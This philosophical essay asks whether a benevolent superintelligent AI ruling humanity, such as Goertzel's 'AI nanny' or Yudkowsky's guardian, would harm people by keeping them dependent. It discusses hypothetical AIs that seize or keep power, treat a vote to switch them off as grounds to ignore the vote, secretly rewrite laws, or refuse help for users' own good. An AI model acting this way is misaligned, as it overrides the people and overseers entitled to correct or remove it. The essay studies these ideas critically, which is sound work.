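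Goertzel argued that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, that nobody can halt it, and that people will be less and less able to monitor it. He also thought that restraining technology permanently would be wrong, so he chose the word "nanny", because a nanny looks after children only until they grow up.

Goertzel's nanny, though, would cede control to "a more intelligent AI" rather than to the people it had looked after. They would spend the 200 years preparing for one decision, what that AI should be like, and he does not describe them governing themselves afterwards. They could launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries if they needed more time, but if they solved the problem in twenty years, they would still have to wait out the other 180. Goertzel answered "Oops" to the worry that somebody might spot a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it was too late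 to undo.

He himself called the idea odious, but defended it as he would defend government, as an unpleasant necessity. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports a more damaging objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that making a nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making any superhuman AI safe. If so, the nanny would not give people the extra time it was meant to provide.

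### Machines that refuse to help

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, worries about what he calls enfeeblement. In a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent. He thinks they did so mainly because everything would have collapsed otherwise, and that grades, honours and Nobel prizes developed around that need. If machines remove the need, the culture of learning might "decay very rapidly". He ranks this with nuclear war and climate change as a disaster, and recommends E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine looks after everyone and people do little except give and listen to lectures.

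Russell wants machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences, and which are never certain what those preferences are. He says that in the long run people do not want to be enfeebled, so a well-designed machine would sometimes decline to help. It would tell you to tie your own shoelaces, as parents do at some point. Such a machine could withdraw from one task at a time, so it would not need a set date for stepping back.

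The plan relies on people continuing to want their independence. The first generation to live with such machines might well insist on it. Their great-grandchildren, who had never tied a shoelace, might see no point in learning, and a machine that served only their preferences would have no reason to refuse to do it for them. Russell could answer that the machine should consider what they would prefer if they knew what they were missing, but it would then have to estimate what people's wiser selves would want, as Yudkowsky's AI does. Russell does not claim to know what a good outcome would look like. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, quotes him wondering why people living alongside a safe superintelligence would get out of bed or go to school. He says he keeps asking others to describe how it might work and that "No one is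 able to do it."

The companies that build AI have mostly written about the opposite arrangement, in which people supervise the machines. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, says that humanity should control how people use and shape AI. OpenAI also promises there not to let anyone use its models for "undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own initiative. A model that followed this would not take over a country for its people's good. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should help users "to make their own best decisions".

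Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) plays a similar role for the company's models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026), it forbids Claude to "kill or disempower" humanity. In its own summary, Anthropic asks its models not to undermine appropriate human oversight "during the current phase of development".

These commitments would rule out the imposed version of the test case, if the models kept to them. They offer less protection against enfeeblement, because people can lose their abilities without anyone seizing or misusing anything. A town council that asked a chatbot to draft every by-law, and passed the drafts unread, would still formally be in control. Anthropic's wording suggests that the present arrangement is temporary. For now the AI is the ward, and its makers will judge when it deserves more trust. If they come to trust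 it to govern, they will have to decide whether people can withdraw that trust.

### Who decides that people are ready?

Colonial trustees usually judged for themselves whether their wards were ready for self-government, and many gained by finding that they were not. A benevolent AI would gain nothing from such a finding, but in Yudkowsky's plan it would still choose the test of readiness and judge the result. It would compare what people chose with its own estimate of what they would choose if they were wiser. When the two differed, either the people were immature or the estimate was wrong, and the people would have no way to tell which. If they voted to switch the AI off and it calculated that they would bitterly regret it, it would treat the vote as evidence that their votes should not count yet.

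In the test case the AI's estimates are good, so perhaps it would be right about this. But in Yudkowsky's plan, votes decide the matter because they agree closely enough with people's considered wishes. If people later became foolish again, the same reasoning would seem to let the AI overrule them again, unless it had already replaced itself with something else. In that case they would govern themselves only as long as the AI judged them wise enough, whereas Locke's son comes of age at twenty-one and remains free even if he is a fool at thirty.

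Yudkowsky did include some human checks. A "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome before the AI started and either approve or reject it. The programmers could also keep an off switch, which would let them stop the AI but not steer it. These checks all come before the AI runs irrevocably, so they guard against a bad beginning but don't ensure that the guardianship ends.

Goertzel's time limit removes the need for an exam to decide whether humanity is ready. It works like the age of majority, which comes too early for some people and too late for others. The weak point is his suggestion of a second term. If people were free to decide on it, they would have a choice that the descendants in the chosen version never get. But after 200 years without running anything, they might choose a second term out of fear.

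People could also decide for themselves when they are ready to govern. The AI might promise to leave once a two-thirds majority had asked it to in three votes spread over ten years. This would show that people consistently wanted to govern themselves, but not that they could do it well. It would at least take the decision away from the AI, and people who could organise three such votes would already have learned something about politics.

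### Does the standard rise with the AI?

If people had to govern as well as the AI before it would step back, every improvement in the AI would raise the standard they had to meet. A fixed competence threshold avoids this, but governing can still get harder if AI makes the world more complicated.

Goertzel deals with half of this. His AI nanny would be strongly inhibited from rapidly increasing its own intelligence, so it would not quickly outpace the people it looked after. But he asks those people to design a safe and far more powerful AI. He says nobody has any idea how to do that, so they might work on it for 200 years without getting closer to a solution.

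Yudkowsky's background rules are a better answer, because they would keep the world simple enough for ordinary adults. He thought the result would be easier to understand than any modern legal system. If he was right, people would not need superhuman abilities to run their schools, courts and budgets, and the AI could not use complexity as a reason to stay. But someone would have to maintain the rules. If the AI kept doing so after voters had taken over everything else, people would be governing themselves within limits they had not set. Whether the AI had stepped back would depend on whether they could change those limits too.

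*Amputation of Destiny* instead suggests raising people's abilities until they can meet even a superhuman standard. A reader commenting on the essay points out that people would not all advance at the same pace. Among six billion people, somebody would want to become a Mind as fast as possible, and the first to succeed would overshadow everyone else just as a machine would have. The commenter considers a rule that nobody may get much smarter much faster than the rest, but finds it odd to hold one person back because others are not ready for them.

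With a fixed threshold, uneven growth is less of a worry, unless the first people to become Minds rebuild the world so that only Minds can understand it.

### A guardian that waits for proof

A small model shows what can happen when a guardian holds on to power until people have proved that they can govern. It is only an illustration, and its numbers come from no data. Let *s* be people's ability to govern, from 0 to 1, and let *p* be the share of public decisions that they make themselves. Each year their ability changes by

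0.1*p*(1 − *s*) − 0.05(1 − *p*)*s*

The first part is learning, which is faster when people decide more and when they have more left to learn. The second part is loss, which covers people who lose skill without practice and newcomers who never learn. Ability stops changing when the two parts are equal, which happens at *s* = 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

| Share of decisions people make | Where their ability settles |
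|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 |
| 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 |

Suppose the guardian lets people make a tenth of the decisions and will not give them more until their ability reaches 0.6. At that share, their ability settles near 0.18, so the guardian never gives them more. Each year it finds them far below the standard and concludes that it was right to be careful. Even if people had an ability of 0.8 when they voted to hand over power, they would fall below 0.6 within seven years and then fail a test they could have passed at the time of the vote.

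To raise people's ability to 0.6, the guardian has to share about 43% of the decisions with them before they are ready. If it shares half, their ability rises from 0.18 and passes 0.6 after about 26 years.

It could also raise their share gradually. If the share always equals their current ability, so that *p* = *s*, the yearly change in ability is 0.05*s*(1 − *s*). This is positive for any *s* between 0 and 1, so ability keeps rising, and it goes from 0.18 to 0.6 in a little under forty years. A more cautious guardian might set the share at half their ability, so that *p* = *s*/2. The yearly change is then −0.025*s*², which is negative whenever *s* is above 0, so ability slowly falls towards zero. A share that tracks ability can therefore still be too small for people to improve.

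The model assumes the developmental argument is correct, so it cannot count as evidence for it. If people can learn to govern through school, work and managing clubs, their ability could reach 0.6 while the guardian made every decision, and waiting to share power would do no harm. The model also treats all decisions alike, although a guardian might share every decision about roads and none about war. It also leaves out the harm from letting people with an ability of 0.18 make half the decisions for a generation. Someone who thinks that harm is too great has to hope that people can learn to govern without practice in governing.

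### When the guardian catches every fall

Kant thought that a few falls would teach people to walk. Yudkowsky's list of ways to help Fred includes letting him pick the wrong box and lose a diamond, so that he takes more care in future. But if a town builds its flood wall in the wrong place, forty people may drown, and only the survivors can learn from the mistake. An AI that cared about the town and foresaw the mistake would find it very hard not to step in.

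A benevolent AI might step in only to prevent disasters. Yudkowsky leaned toward this approach when he suggested that his AI should need much less agreement to keep people out of a terrible future than to steer them into a particular good one. A town could then put its school on the wrong site and live with the mistake for thirty years, but the AI would stop it from building a dam that was going to burst.

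People can learn a great deal while protected from the worst effects of their mistakes, as long as they notice the mistakes. A trapeze artist who falls into a net still learns that she let go too late. But if an AI quietly strengthened a town's weak dam overnight, the townspeople would go on believing that they were good at building dams.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI "that will shut up and help" because he feared that if it argued with people or showed them its reasoning, they would consult it instead of working out their own philosophies. Its silence might protect their independence of mind but also hide their mistakes from them. His background rules could ease this conflict, because people can learn from a predictable world without anyone explaining it. If an unsafe dam could never be finished, just as a badly unbalanced tower cannot stand, engineers would learn the limits from failed attempts.

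If a guardian AI's rules protected people from catastrophe, nobody would ever decide whether a dam was safe enough or a war worth the risk. People would most need to be good at those decisions when the guardian left. It would not really have left if its rules stayed in place, but withdrawing them would expose people to real catastrophes they had no experience of handling. Realistic exercises could provide some of that experience, as flight simulators do for pilots who have never lost an engine.

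### Politics as an exercise

In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), the Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster gave a reason to doubt that exercises could replace real self-government. He agreed that politics can benefit the people who take part in it, but called the benefits "essentially by-products". People get them only while trying to achieve something else, and lose them if they make the benefits their main purpose. Because there is no elegant way to lose at chess, he wrote, a player cannot aim at elegance without caring about winning.

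Elster's political example is the Chartists, who campaigned for the vote in nineteenth-century Britain. The historian E. P. Thompson had remarked that the movement did its members a lot of good although they never got what they demanded. Elster agreed, but pointed out that they gained self-respect because they were serious, and they were serious because they thought they might win.

An observer can still praise politics for its side effects. In *Trial by Jury Considered As A Political Institution*, an excerpt from *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville held that the jury matters far more for its effects on the community than for its effects on court decisions. Elster saw nothing wrong with saying this afterwards and from a distance, but he saw a problem with offering it in public as the reason to set up an institution. Jurors told that the trial was mainly for their own improvement would have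 less reason to worry about the verdict.

Suppose the AI set up a parliament to develop its subjects' characters but secretly rewrote any law that mattered. Once the members found out, they would only be playing at politics. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the Culture, where people get "cute little roles" that any Mind could perform better in an instant. Elster's argument also adds a difficulty to Mill's dilemma about the despot whose well-educated subjects demand power. A despot who would never give up power might be unable to educate them that well, because he could offer them only pretend politics.

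Elster's argument does not as clearly rule out handing over real decisions for the sake of education. A hospital lets a trainee surgeon operate partly so that she will learn. She knows this but still concentrates, because she has a patient to treat. Similarly, an AI could let a town plan its own roads, openly admit that it hoped the townspeople would learn from doing so, and still expect them to care where the roads went. But the hospital also needs to replace senior surgeons when they retire, and a permanent AI ruler would have no such need. Its subjects could fairly ask why they should accept worse roads for the sake of their own development.

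A temporary guardian could tell people that they will soon have to build roads without it. That would give them a practical reason to take even exercises with no real stakes seriously, just as pilots take simulators seriously because they are going to fly. But people have to believe that the guardian will leave. If it can postpone its departure whenever it judges them unready, they will eventually stop believing it and lose that reason to take the training seriously.

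This favours a date that the AI cannot move, with people making a growing share of the real decisions before it arrives. Such a schedule needs no test of readiness and lets people practise before they have proved themselves, but it cannot guarantee that they will be ready. The AI would have to leave on that date even if it expected them to govern badly and some of them to die as a result. An AI that cared only about their welfare would then have a reason to break its promise.

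## Is permanent childhood a harm if life otherwise goes well?

An AI that broke its promise to leave because it expected people to govern badly would be acting for their welfare as it understood it. Whether they would be better off if it stayed depends on what welfare includes. If welfare is only health, safety and pleasant days, the AI should stay, but if growing up is part of a good life, people lose something every year it stays.

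Defenders of self-government often say that it matters apart from its outcomes, but they can mean different things by this. Some mean that it matters apart from how life feels. A man whose friends mock him behind his back may enjoy every day, yet few people would want to be him, so a life can apparently go worse in ways that its owner never feels. Others mean that it matters apart from how well people's lives go on any measure. Nothing can be a harm in that sense, since a harm makes someone's life go worse, although an act might still wrong a person whose life was no worse for it. Still others mean that it matters apart from all its consequences. The developmental argument doesn't make that claim, because stunted abilities would be a consequence of how a country is run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on democracy accordingly classes the improvement Mill hoped for in citizens'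 characters as an instrumental benefit, along with good laws.

Permanent childhood could therefore be a harm that nobody feels, but only if it made someone's life worse than it would otherwise have been.

### Worse than what?

In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) defends the common view that an event harms you overall if your life goes worse on the whole than it would have without that event. The event need not take anything from you. If a thief steals medicine you are carrying to a dying woman, he harms her, although he has only kept a benefit from reaching her. So a guardian could harm people merely by keeping them from growing.

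Hanna accepts that this makes many small things harms. In one example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker talks him out of handing them over. Hanna thinks the Joker harms Robin a little, and that Batman does too by changing his mind. But calling something a harm doesn't settle how strong a reason anyone has to avoid it. Batman may have good reasons to keep the clubs, and an AI might have good reasons to go on ruling people even if its rule harmed them.

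The account also concerns overall harm, and something can be bad for you in one respect but good on balance, as a painful operation often is. AI rule might limit people's growth and still leave them much better off.

Whether permanent childhood is a harm depends heavily on the alternative. In the test case, people would otherwise have governed themselves and been sicker, poorer and less safe. If the alternative were an AI that gave excellent advice and left them the final decision, they might keep most of the health and safety and also grow up.

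It also depends on what makes a life go well. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the main theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists, and treats perfectionism as a version of the last. A contented subject of the AI fares differently under each:

| Theory | What makes a life go well | Does lasting dependence make hers go worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure and the absence of pain | Only if it makes her life less pleasant |
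| Desire theory | Getting what she wants | Only if it frustrates something she wants |
| Objective list | Certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, whether or not she wants them | In one respect, if the list includes running her own affairs together with others |
| Perfectionism | Developing and exercising human capacities | In one respect, if governing is an important human capacity |

Desire theorists have tried to explain what is wrong with being content because you know nothing else. One of their problem cases is a young monk, an orphan who has lived in a monastery since early childhood. He can stay or leave to work as a cook or a gardener, and he stays because he has no idea what the other lives would be like. He gets what he wants, but he might have been much happier as a gardener. Some theorists therefore judge what is good for him by what he would want if he knew all the facts.

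That helps the monk less than it seems to because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, getting something you would want if you knew more does not satisfy any desire you actually have. If a woman born under the AI has no wish to govern, a share in government satisfies none of her desires, however much she would want it if she understood it. Anyone who insists that it would benefit her anyway has given up the desire theory for an objective list that includes self-government.

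### Ninety against eighty

Suppose a woman's life would contain 90 units of felt well-being under the AI and 80 in a self-governing country. Suppose also that she would mature fully in the self-governing country and not at all under the AI. Let *w* be the value to her of maturing, in the same units. Her life is then worth 90 under the AI and 80 + *w* in the self-governing country, so the AI's rule harms her only if *w* is greater than 10.

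A hedonist sets *w* at zero, because any pleasure she would have taken in governing is already counted in the 80. A perfectionist sets it higher, but perfectionism alone doesn't determine whether it should be 5 or 50. Someone could value growth for its own sake, give it a weight of 8, and still conclude that the AI has made her better off.

The example also overstates the growth people lose under the AI, because a nurse or a parent in the test case grows up to some extent without governing anything. If private life gives her a share *g* of the growth she would otherwise have had, the AI deprives her only of the rest, and *w* has to exceed 10/(1 − *g*) before its rule harms her.

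| Share of her growth that private life provides | Value that full growth must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Half | 20 |
| Four-fifths | 50 |
| Nineteen-twentieths | 200 |

If four-fifths of her growth is secure, a critic of the AI would have to value full growth at more than 50 units, well over a third of everything good in her self-governing life. We can't tell from the experiments on juries and factory meetings how large *g* is. But the less self-government adds to what people learn elsewhere, the more extreme the critic's view of growth has to be.

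The alternative matters just as much. If she would otherwise have lived in a country where an AI advised and people decided, her felt well-being might have been 88, a gap of only 2. Even with four-fifths of her growth secure, *w* then has to exceed only 10. A critic with moderate views about growth could say that the AI harmed her by ruling when it could have advised, while admitting that she was better off than she would have been under an unaided parliament.

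Adding the two values together assumes that neither affects how much the other is worth. But maturity may be worth little to someone in constant pain, or it may make every other good worth more. We can conclude from the numbers only that a critic has to do more than say that growth has some value.

### The contented infant

Hedonists think *w* is zero, and the best-known arguments against them use examples of pleasant lives that hardly anyone would choose. In *Death*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1970) described an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian meets all his remaining wants, and his happiness consists in "a full stomach and a dry diaper". Most people would think this a terrible misfortune for the man himself as well as for his family.

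It is hard to say who suffers the misfortune. The man doesn't mind his condition, and nobody pitied him when he was in the same state at three months old. Nagel answers that we should consider the person he was and the person he could be now, not only the oversized baby in front of us. He thinks much of what is good or bad for people depends on their history and possibilities as well as their current state. This is also why betrayal can be bad for someone who never finds out. Discovering a friend's betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, not the other way round.

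The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point with an imaginary machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel. You would not know you were attached to it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake because "We want to do certain things" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and the machine would only make us feel as though we had done them.

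Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from writing novels if they care about the novels and don't think about the pleasure. Caring about real achievements would then be a useful habit that could make us recoil from the machine even if nothing would be wrong with life on it. This might explain the reaction, but hedonists still have to accept something hard to believe, that the injured man was lucky if his custodian made him a little happier than he was before the injury.

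Yet we can't learn much about the size of *w* from either case. The injured man has lost speech, work, friendship and nearly everything else an adult can do, while the people in the test case have lost one kind of activity. Someone who would give up almost anything to avoid becoming an infant might give up very little to keep a seat on the town council. Nozick's machine is even further from the test case, because people in the test case really write their novels and raise their children. The machine is more like the sham parliament whose laws an AI secretly rewrites, because its members would only feel as though they were governing.

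Some philosophers hold that children need their own theory of well-being. If happiness is most of what matters for a small child, a defender of the AI might say that its subjects are doing well by the standard that fits them. But that standard cannot depend on how developed a person happens to be. If it did, reducing an adult to a child's level, as happens to Nagel's injured man, could never harm him, because the standard would change too. So anyone who finds the AI's subjects childish has a reason to judge their lives by an adult standard.

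### People who have known both lives

If maturity is worth something beyond the pleasures it brings, one way to estimate how much is the test Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* for comparing pleasures. If nearly everyone who knows two pleasures well prefers one of them, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, then it is a better kind of pleasure. Mill thought that people with experience of both prefer a life that uses their higher abilities, and that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that fools are better satisfied. He allowed that people with small capacities are more easily contented, but denied that this makes them happier. He concluded that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that a fool who disagrees does so because he knows only his own side of the question.

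By this test, the contentment of people born under the AI would be weak evidence, because they would never have governed themselves. But nobody alive today has lived under a benevolent AI ruler, so people who are certain they would rather govern themselves have also experienced only one of the two conditions.

The best judges would be the adults who voted for the handover, a few years afterwards. They would remember the town meetings and budget arguments, and would know what life was like without them. Mill's test excludes preferences that come from a feeling of moral obligation, so if a woman would go back only because she thought citizens ought to govern, her preference would not count. If nearly all the others said they would never go back, the test would favour the AI.

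Mill's explanation for such results was that people turn to lower pleasures because they have already lost the ability to enjoy higher ones. He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", which dies in most people if their work and company give them no chance to use it. That may be true of some of the voters, but their preference doesn't prove it, just as contentment wouldn't prove that the AI's schools had failed. Someone would have to ask the voters early, before their abilities could have faded much, or test separately whether they could still follow a budget and enjoy arguing about it.

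People who give up public office provide some evidence. A councillor who retires after two terms and never attends another meeting has experienced, on a small scale, both governing and leaving it to others. She keeps her vote, so she has not tried the AI's arrangement, and her choice to stay away may reflect tiredness rather than wisdom. Still, many people seem to leave politics without feeling that they have become fools.

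Mill's test also compares pleasures, so it might show only that the numbers in the example are wrong. Michael Hauskeller explains part of Mill's view as a claim about human nature, that people need specifically human pleasures and would become bored and depressed without them. If governing were one of those pleasures, people under the AI would become miserable and their felt well-being would fall below 90. That would be a strong objection to an actual AI ruler, but it wouldn't show that people who never become bored or depressed are still worse off.

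### People who never had adult powers

Nagel's injured man lost the adult mind he once had, whereas a woman born a century after the vote never had the abilities that the AI's rule denies her. Nagel recognized that lacking an ability is not always a misfortune. He wrote that "blindness or near-blindness is not a misfortune for a mole" and would not be one for people either if it were the natural condition of the human race.

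The woman's inability to govern is not natural in this way. Nothing about her brain prevents her from learning to govern, and her great-grandparents did learn. She is more like a child with good eyes whose parents keep her in a dark cellar. That child is unfortunate although she has never seen anything. The woman's condition is no less unfortunate because everyone else in her country shares it. Nagel makes this point about death. If the normal human lifespan were a thousand years, dying at eighty would be a tragedy, so our own deaths may simply be "a more widespread tragedy".

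But Nagel also thinks that we mind death partly because we know from living what we will lose, whereas a mole cannot appreciate sight. The woman has had no chance to appreciate governing. She could read about it, as people read about life at sea, without feeling that anything is missing from her own life.

Perfectionists can say that a woman who never uses an important human capacity is worse off whether she misses it or not. On the view that *Prudential Perfectionism* examines, what is good for a creature depends on the capacities characteristic of its kind, so a cat's good differs from a person's. But perfectionists still have to show that governing is an important human capacity. Reasoning and cooperating with others are, but she does both at the hospital where she works. For much of recorded history, most people had little say in how their countries were run. A perfectionist who thinks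 governing is essential has to say, as Mill might have, that all of them led stunted lives, including the great poets and physicians among them.

### People who would not otherwise have existed

The comparative account of harm is hard to apply to people born after the handover. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, pointed out that who comes to exist depends on exactly when people conceive their children, and that large social changes affect that timing for nearly everyone. Few of us could truthfully say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways or cars.

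A handover to an AI would be at least as large a change. If the vote had gone the other way, people would have taken different jobs, moved to different towns and had different children. After a century, probably nobody alive would have existed without the vote, so the woman cannot say that it made her life worse than it would have been. The same goes for people born long after an AI had seized power.

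The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Parfit's example of a community that uses up its natural resources. People live slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The later people owe their existence to that choice, so if their lives are worth living, the choice has not made any of them worse off. Most people still think the community should have conserved the resources.

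Some philosophers conclude that such choices are not wrong. David Boonin thinks so if the resulting lives are worth living, as they plainly are in the test case. Others think that a choice can be bad for people without leaving them worse off than they would otherwise be. A more common response is to compare the people who will exist with the different people who would have existed, and to prefer the future in which lives go better, whether or not anyone in particular is worse off.

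That response lets a critic object to the vote, but it brings back the earlier calculation. The comparison is now between two women rather than two possible lives of one woman. One has a guarded life worth 90, and the other has a self-governing life worth 80 + *w*. The self-governing future is better only if *w* is greater than 10. On a view that counts the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, the guarded future would have a further large advantage if the AI could feed twice as many people.

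The non-identity argument is a better defense for the voters than for the AI. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree, for $50,000, to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. They could say that without the contract this child would never have existed. An owner who still holds him at twenty can't use that defense, because freeing him would make the same person better off. Similarly, if the AI gave up power when the woman was ten, she would be the same person and could grow up in a country that governed itself.

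Unfortunately, that country might be a bad place to grow up, since nobody there would know how to run it. Suppose that a sudden handover in any given year would make life worse for everyone alive. Then the AI does no harm by staying one more year, and the same is true every year after that. But a handover spread over thirty years might have been much better for the woman than either the AI staying or leaving suddenly. If so, the AI's policy of never leaving has harmed her, even though no single year's decision to stay did.

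### Lives against growth

All these arguments concern what people lose by living under the AI. Richard Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, makes the case for looking first at what they gain. "Any political regime is a tool, to be assessed entirely by the consequences," he writes. In his view, people have no basic right to a vote, but they should have a vote where giving it to them produces better results than any available alternative.

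Arneson imagines five strangers stranded on a steep mountain who must rope together to get down. Three are experienced climbers and two know nothing about mountains. The two novices demand an equal say because the decisions affect them equally, and the climbers refuse. Arneson sides with the climbers, arguing that nobody has a right to a share in decisions if it makes them worse and other people suffer as a result.

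Arneson then removes the features that might explain away this verdict. He still thinks the two have no right to a say if a mistake would lead only to broken bones or a bitterly cold night. To test whether the emergency is what justifies command, he imagines a mountain so tall that the five spend their whole lives climbing down it. He thinks this does not weaken the case for the experts either.

The three may let the beginners leave the rope and go down alone at their own risk. They refuse the beginners a say in the route because a bad one endangers everybody, so his argument does not rest on paternalism.

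Arneson adds an example in which submission is a duty. A boat full of refugees sinks off a crowded beach, and only a few trained lifeguards can organise the bathers quickly enough to save everyone. The bathers have a duty to help, which requires them to obey the lifeguards rather than swim out in whatever direction seems best to them. Arneson extends this to whole societies, arguing that if only a nondemocratic government could work well, people would have a duty to cooperate with it. He calls this a "big if", and he is not recommending any actual dictator. But the test case assumes that the AI does govern better, so the condition that real rulers fail to meet is met here.

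Suppose the AI prevents a war that would have killed a million people, and the famine that would have followed. A man who would have died at thirty gets to see his daughter grow up, while a woman elsewhere has slightly poorer judgement about public spending than she would have had without the AI. It seems monstrous to tell the man that he should have died for the sake of that woman's political education.

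Arneson can accept most of what Mill said about character. He grants that rule by experts might produce better laws but still leave people worse off, for example because giving people the vote makes them more public-spirited and more willing to cooperate. Growth in character then counts as one result of a regime, to be weighed against others such as famine.

Anyone willing to add up small gains to many people could prefer self-government even if it caused an appalling number of early deaths. Suppose everyone under the AI lives to eighty, while in a self-governing country one person in ten dies at forty because of the government's mistakes and everyone else lives to eighty. The average life there would still last 76 years, so people would be better off on average without the AI if self-government made each year a little more than 5 per cent better.

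The objection is that nobody lives the average life, since nine people in ten would get slightly better years and the tenth would lose half a lifetime. If we compare losses person by person, the one who dies has by far the strongest complaint. Societies do accept some deaths for the sake of smaller benefits to many people, as when they allow cars. But the benefits of cars are obvious, whereas the benefit here is a kind of maturity that many recipients might not want.

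### What perfectionists can reply

A perfectionist might say that no amount of comfort can make up for a lack of maturity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a soul in heaven who must choose between eighty years of human life and the life of an oyster, which has faint pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. But people living under the AI still become surgeons and poets, so their lives are much richer than an oyster's. Famine also takes away more than comfort, because a child who starves at six never reaches maturity. If growth matters most, perfectionists have especially strong reason to want the famine prevented.

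Perfectionists may even have to prefer rule by the AI, judged by their own standard of human development. Its subjects are healthier, richer and better taught, and they have the time that people elsewhere spend on governing themselves. Such a country could produce more good mathematicians, musicians and parents than a self-governing one, and so more human development in total. A perfectionist who still objects must give political ability a special weight, so that gains in other abilities cannot make up for its loss.

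There may be a moral reason to give it special weight. Mill hoped that jurors would learn to care about the public as well as themselves, and that seems more important than learning the violin. But *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction* (Arneson, 2009) distinguishes the life that is best for a person from the morally best life. Learning to care about strangers may make a juror a better man but also make him sleep worse. And if his concern is valuable mainly because strangers need it, it is less valuable in a country where the AI already looks after them.

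Perfectionists also face the charge of elitism, since they claim to know what is good for people who neither want it nor enjoy it. Some philosophers avoid the charge by counting a good only if the person welcomes it, so that playing the piano benefits a girl who likes it but not one who hates it. This compromise is sensible in ordinary cases, but it undermines the perfectionist case against the AI. People born under a successful guardian may have no interest in governing, and the compromise then implies that they lose nothing by never doing it. Perfectionists who reject the compromise can fairly reply that a theory may be both elitist and true. They can also deny that their theory permits anyone to force maturity on people, because a view about what is good for someone does not settle what others may do to her.

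Their best reply is to limit the AI's guardianship to decisions about armies and food reserves, which were the only ones the man saved from the war needed it to make. People could grow up by governing everything else, including school sites and opera houses, without anyone having to die so that they could learn.

People also die because of ordinary government decisions, a few at a time. A council that chooses the cheaper junction may cause one more fatal crash every two years, and a health ministry that funds the wrong screening programme may lose hundreds of patients without anybody noticing. If the AI should decide whenever its judgement would save a life, people would have very little left to decide except matters like the opera house. If people should decide about junctions, perfectionists have to admit that some people will die because their neighbours are still learning. Keeping the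 extra risk small would help, but nobody would need the skill, since the AI could go on planning junctions for ever. The growth itself would therefore have to justify the deaths.

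## Would rule by a benevolent AI be wrong even if people did mature?

People's growth may matter too little to outweigh their lives, but they could lose other things under an AI ruler. Suppose their schools, clubs and public debates help them mature so fully that they could already run the budget and the courts competently, though less well than the AI. If something is still wrong with their position, stunted growth cannot explain it.

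People can be mature or immature, and they can have a master or not, which gives four cases:

| | Under an AI ruler they cannot remove | Governing themselves, with an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mature people | They could govern but may not | They govern, and make some mistakes the AI would have avoided |
| Immature people | They could not govern and may not | They may govern, but pass the adviser's drafts unread |

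The mature people who govern themselves can't complain that they have a master or that they haven't grown up, although Arneson would point to the patients who die because of their mistakes. The immature people with an adviser have no master, since they can refuse its next draft, but they haven't grown up. The immature subjects of the AI can make both complaints. The mature subjects have grown up, so any objection they have to the AI's rule doesn't depend on growth.

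### The pets of a kind owner

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that nobody should hope for this, because "The pets of kind owners are still pets". Most researchers who fear superhuman AI look for ways to make it friendly, but Sparrow thinks this would leave the main problem unsolved.

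He relies on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, in which someone dominates you to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices you are in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if they can interfere or not as they please, and nothing forces them to respect your interests as you judge them. Pettit compares someone with a lenient master to a horse whose rider lets it go where it likes. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes a passage in which he writes that freedom requires both open doors and "no doorkeeper" who could shut, jam or hide a door with little consequence for himself.

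On this account, a tax interferes with citizens who would rather keep their money, but it does not dominate them or make them unfree if they can effectively contest it. The AI dominates its mature subjects even though it hardly interferes with them. They choose their own work, partners and religion, but they keep these freedoms only because the AI lets them.

Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government has to listen to reasons, and citizens have to be able to stop it when its reasons do not convince them, which they can ultimately do because they could overthrow it. The AI in the test case might hold hearings before every decision and change its plans whenever someone produced a good argument, but its subjects still could not stop it.

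Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which says that free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery because none of them is at another's mercy. He expects people to pander to a superhuman AI as dogs and cats work to please their owners. That seems doubtful in the test case, where people have called for the AI's removal for a century and suffered nothing for it. Flattering a ruler is also partly a matter of character, and mature people might refuse to do it. So if Sparrow objected only that AI rule would make people servile, his objection would be another one about human development. But his main objection is to the AI's power over people, and it applies whether or not they are servile.

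Sparrow thinks that even an AI that will never want to harm anyone would dominate people if it had the power to harm them. He accepts that people would stay free if the AI's design made it impossible for it to act against their interests, but he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superhuman mind, or that a mind with them would count as a genuine agent. He also points out that making the AI's motives permanent would make any mistakes in them permanent too.

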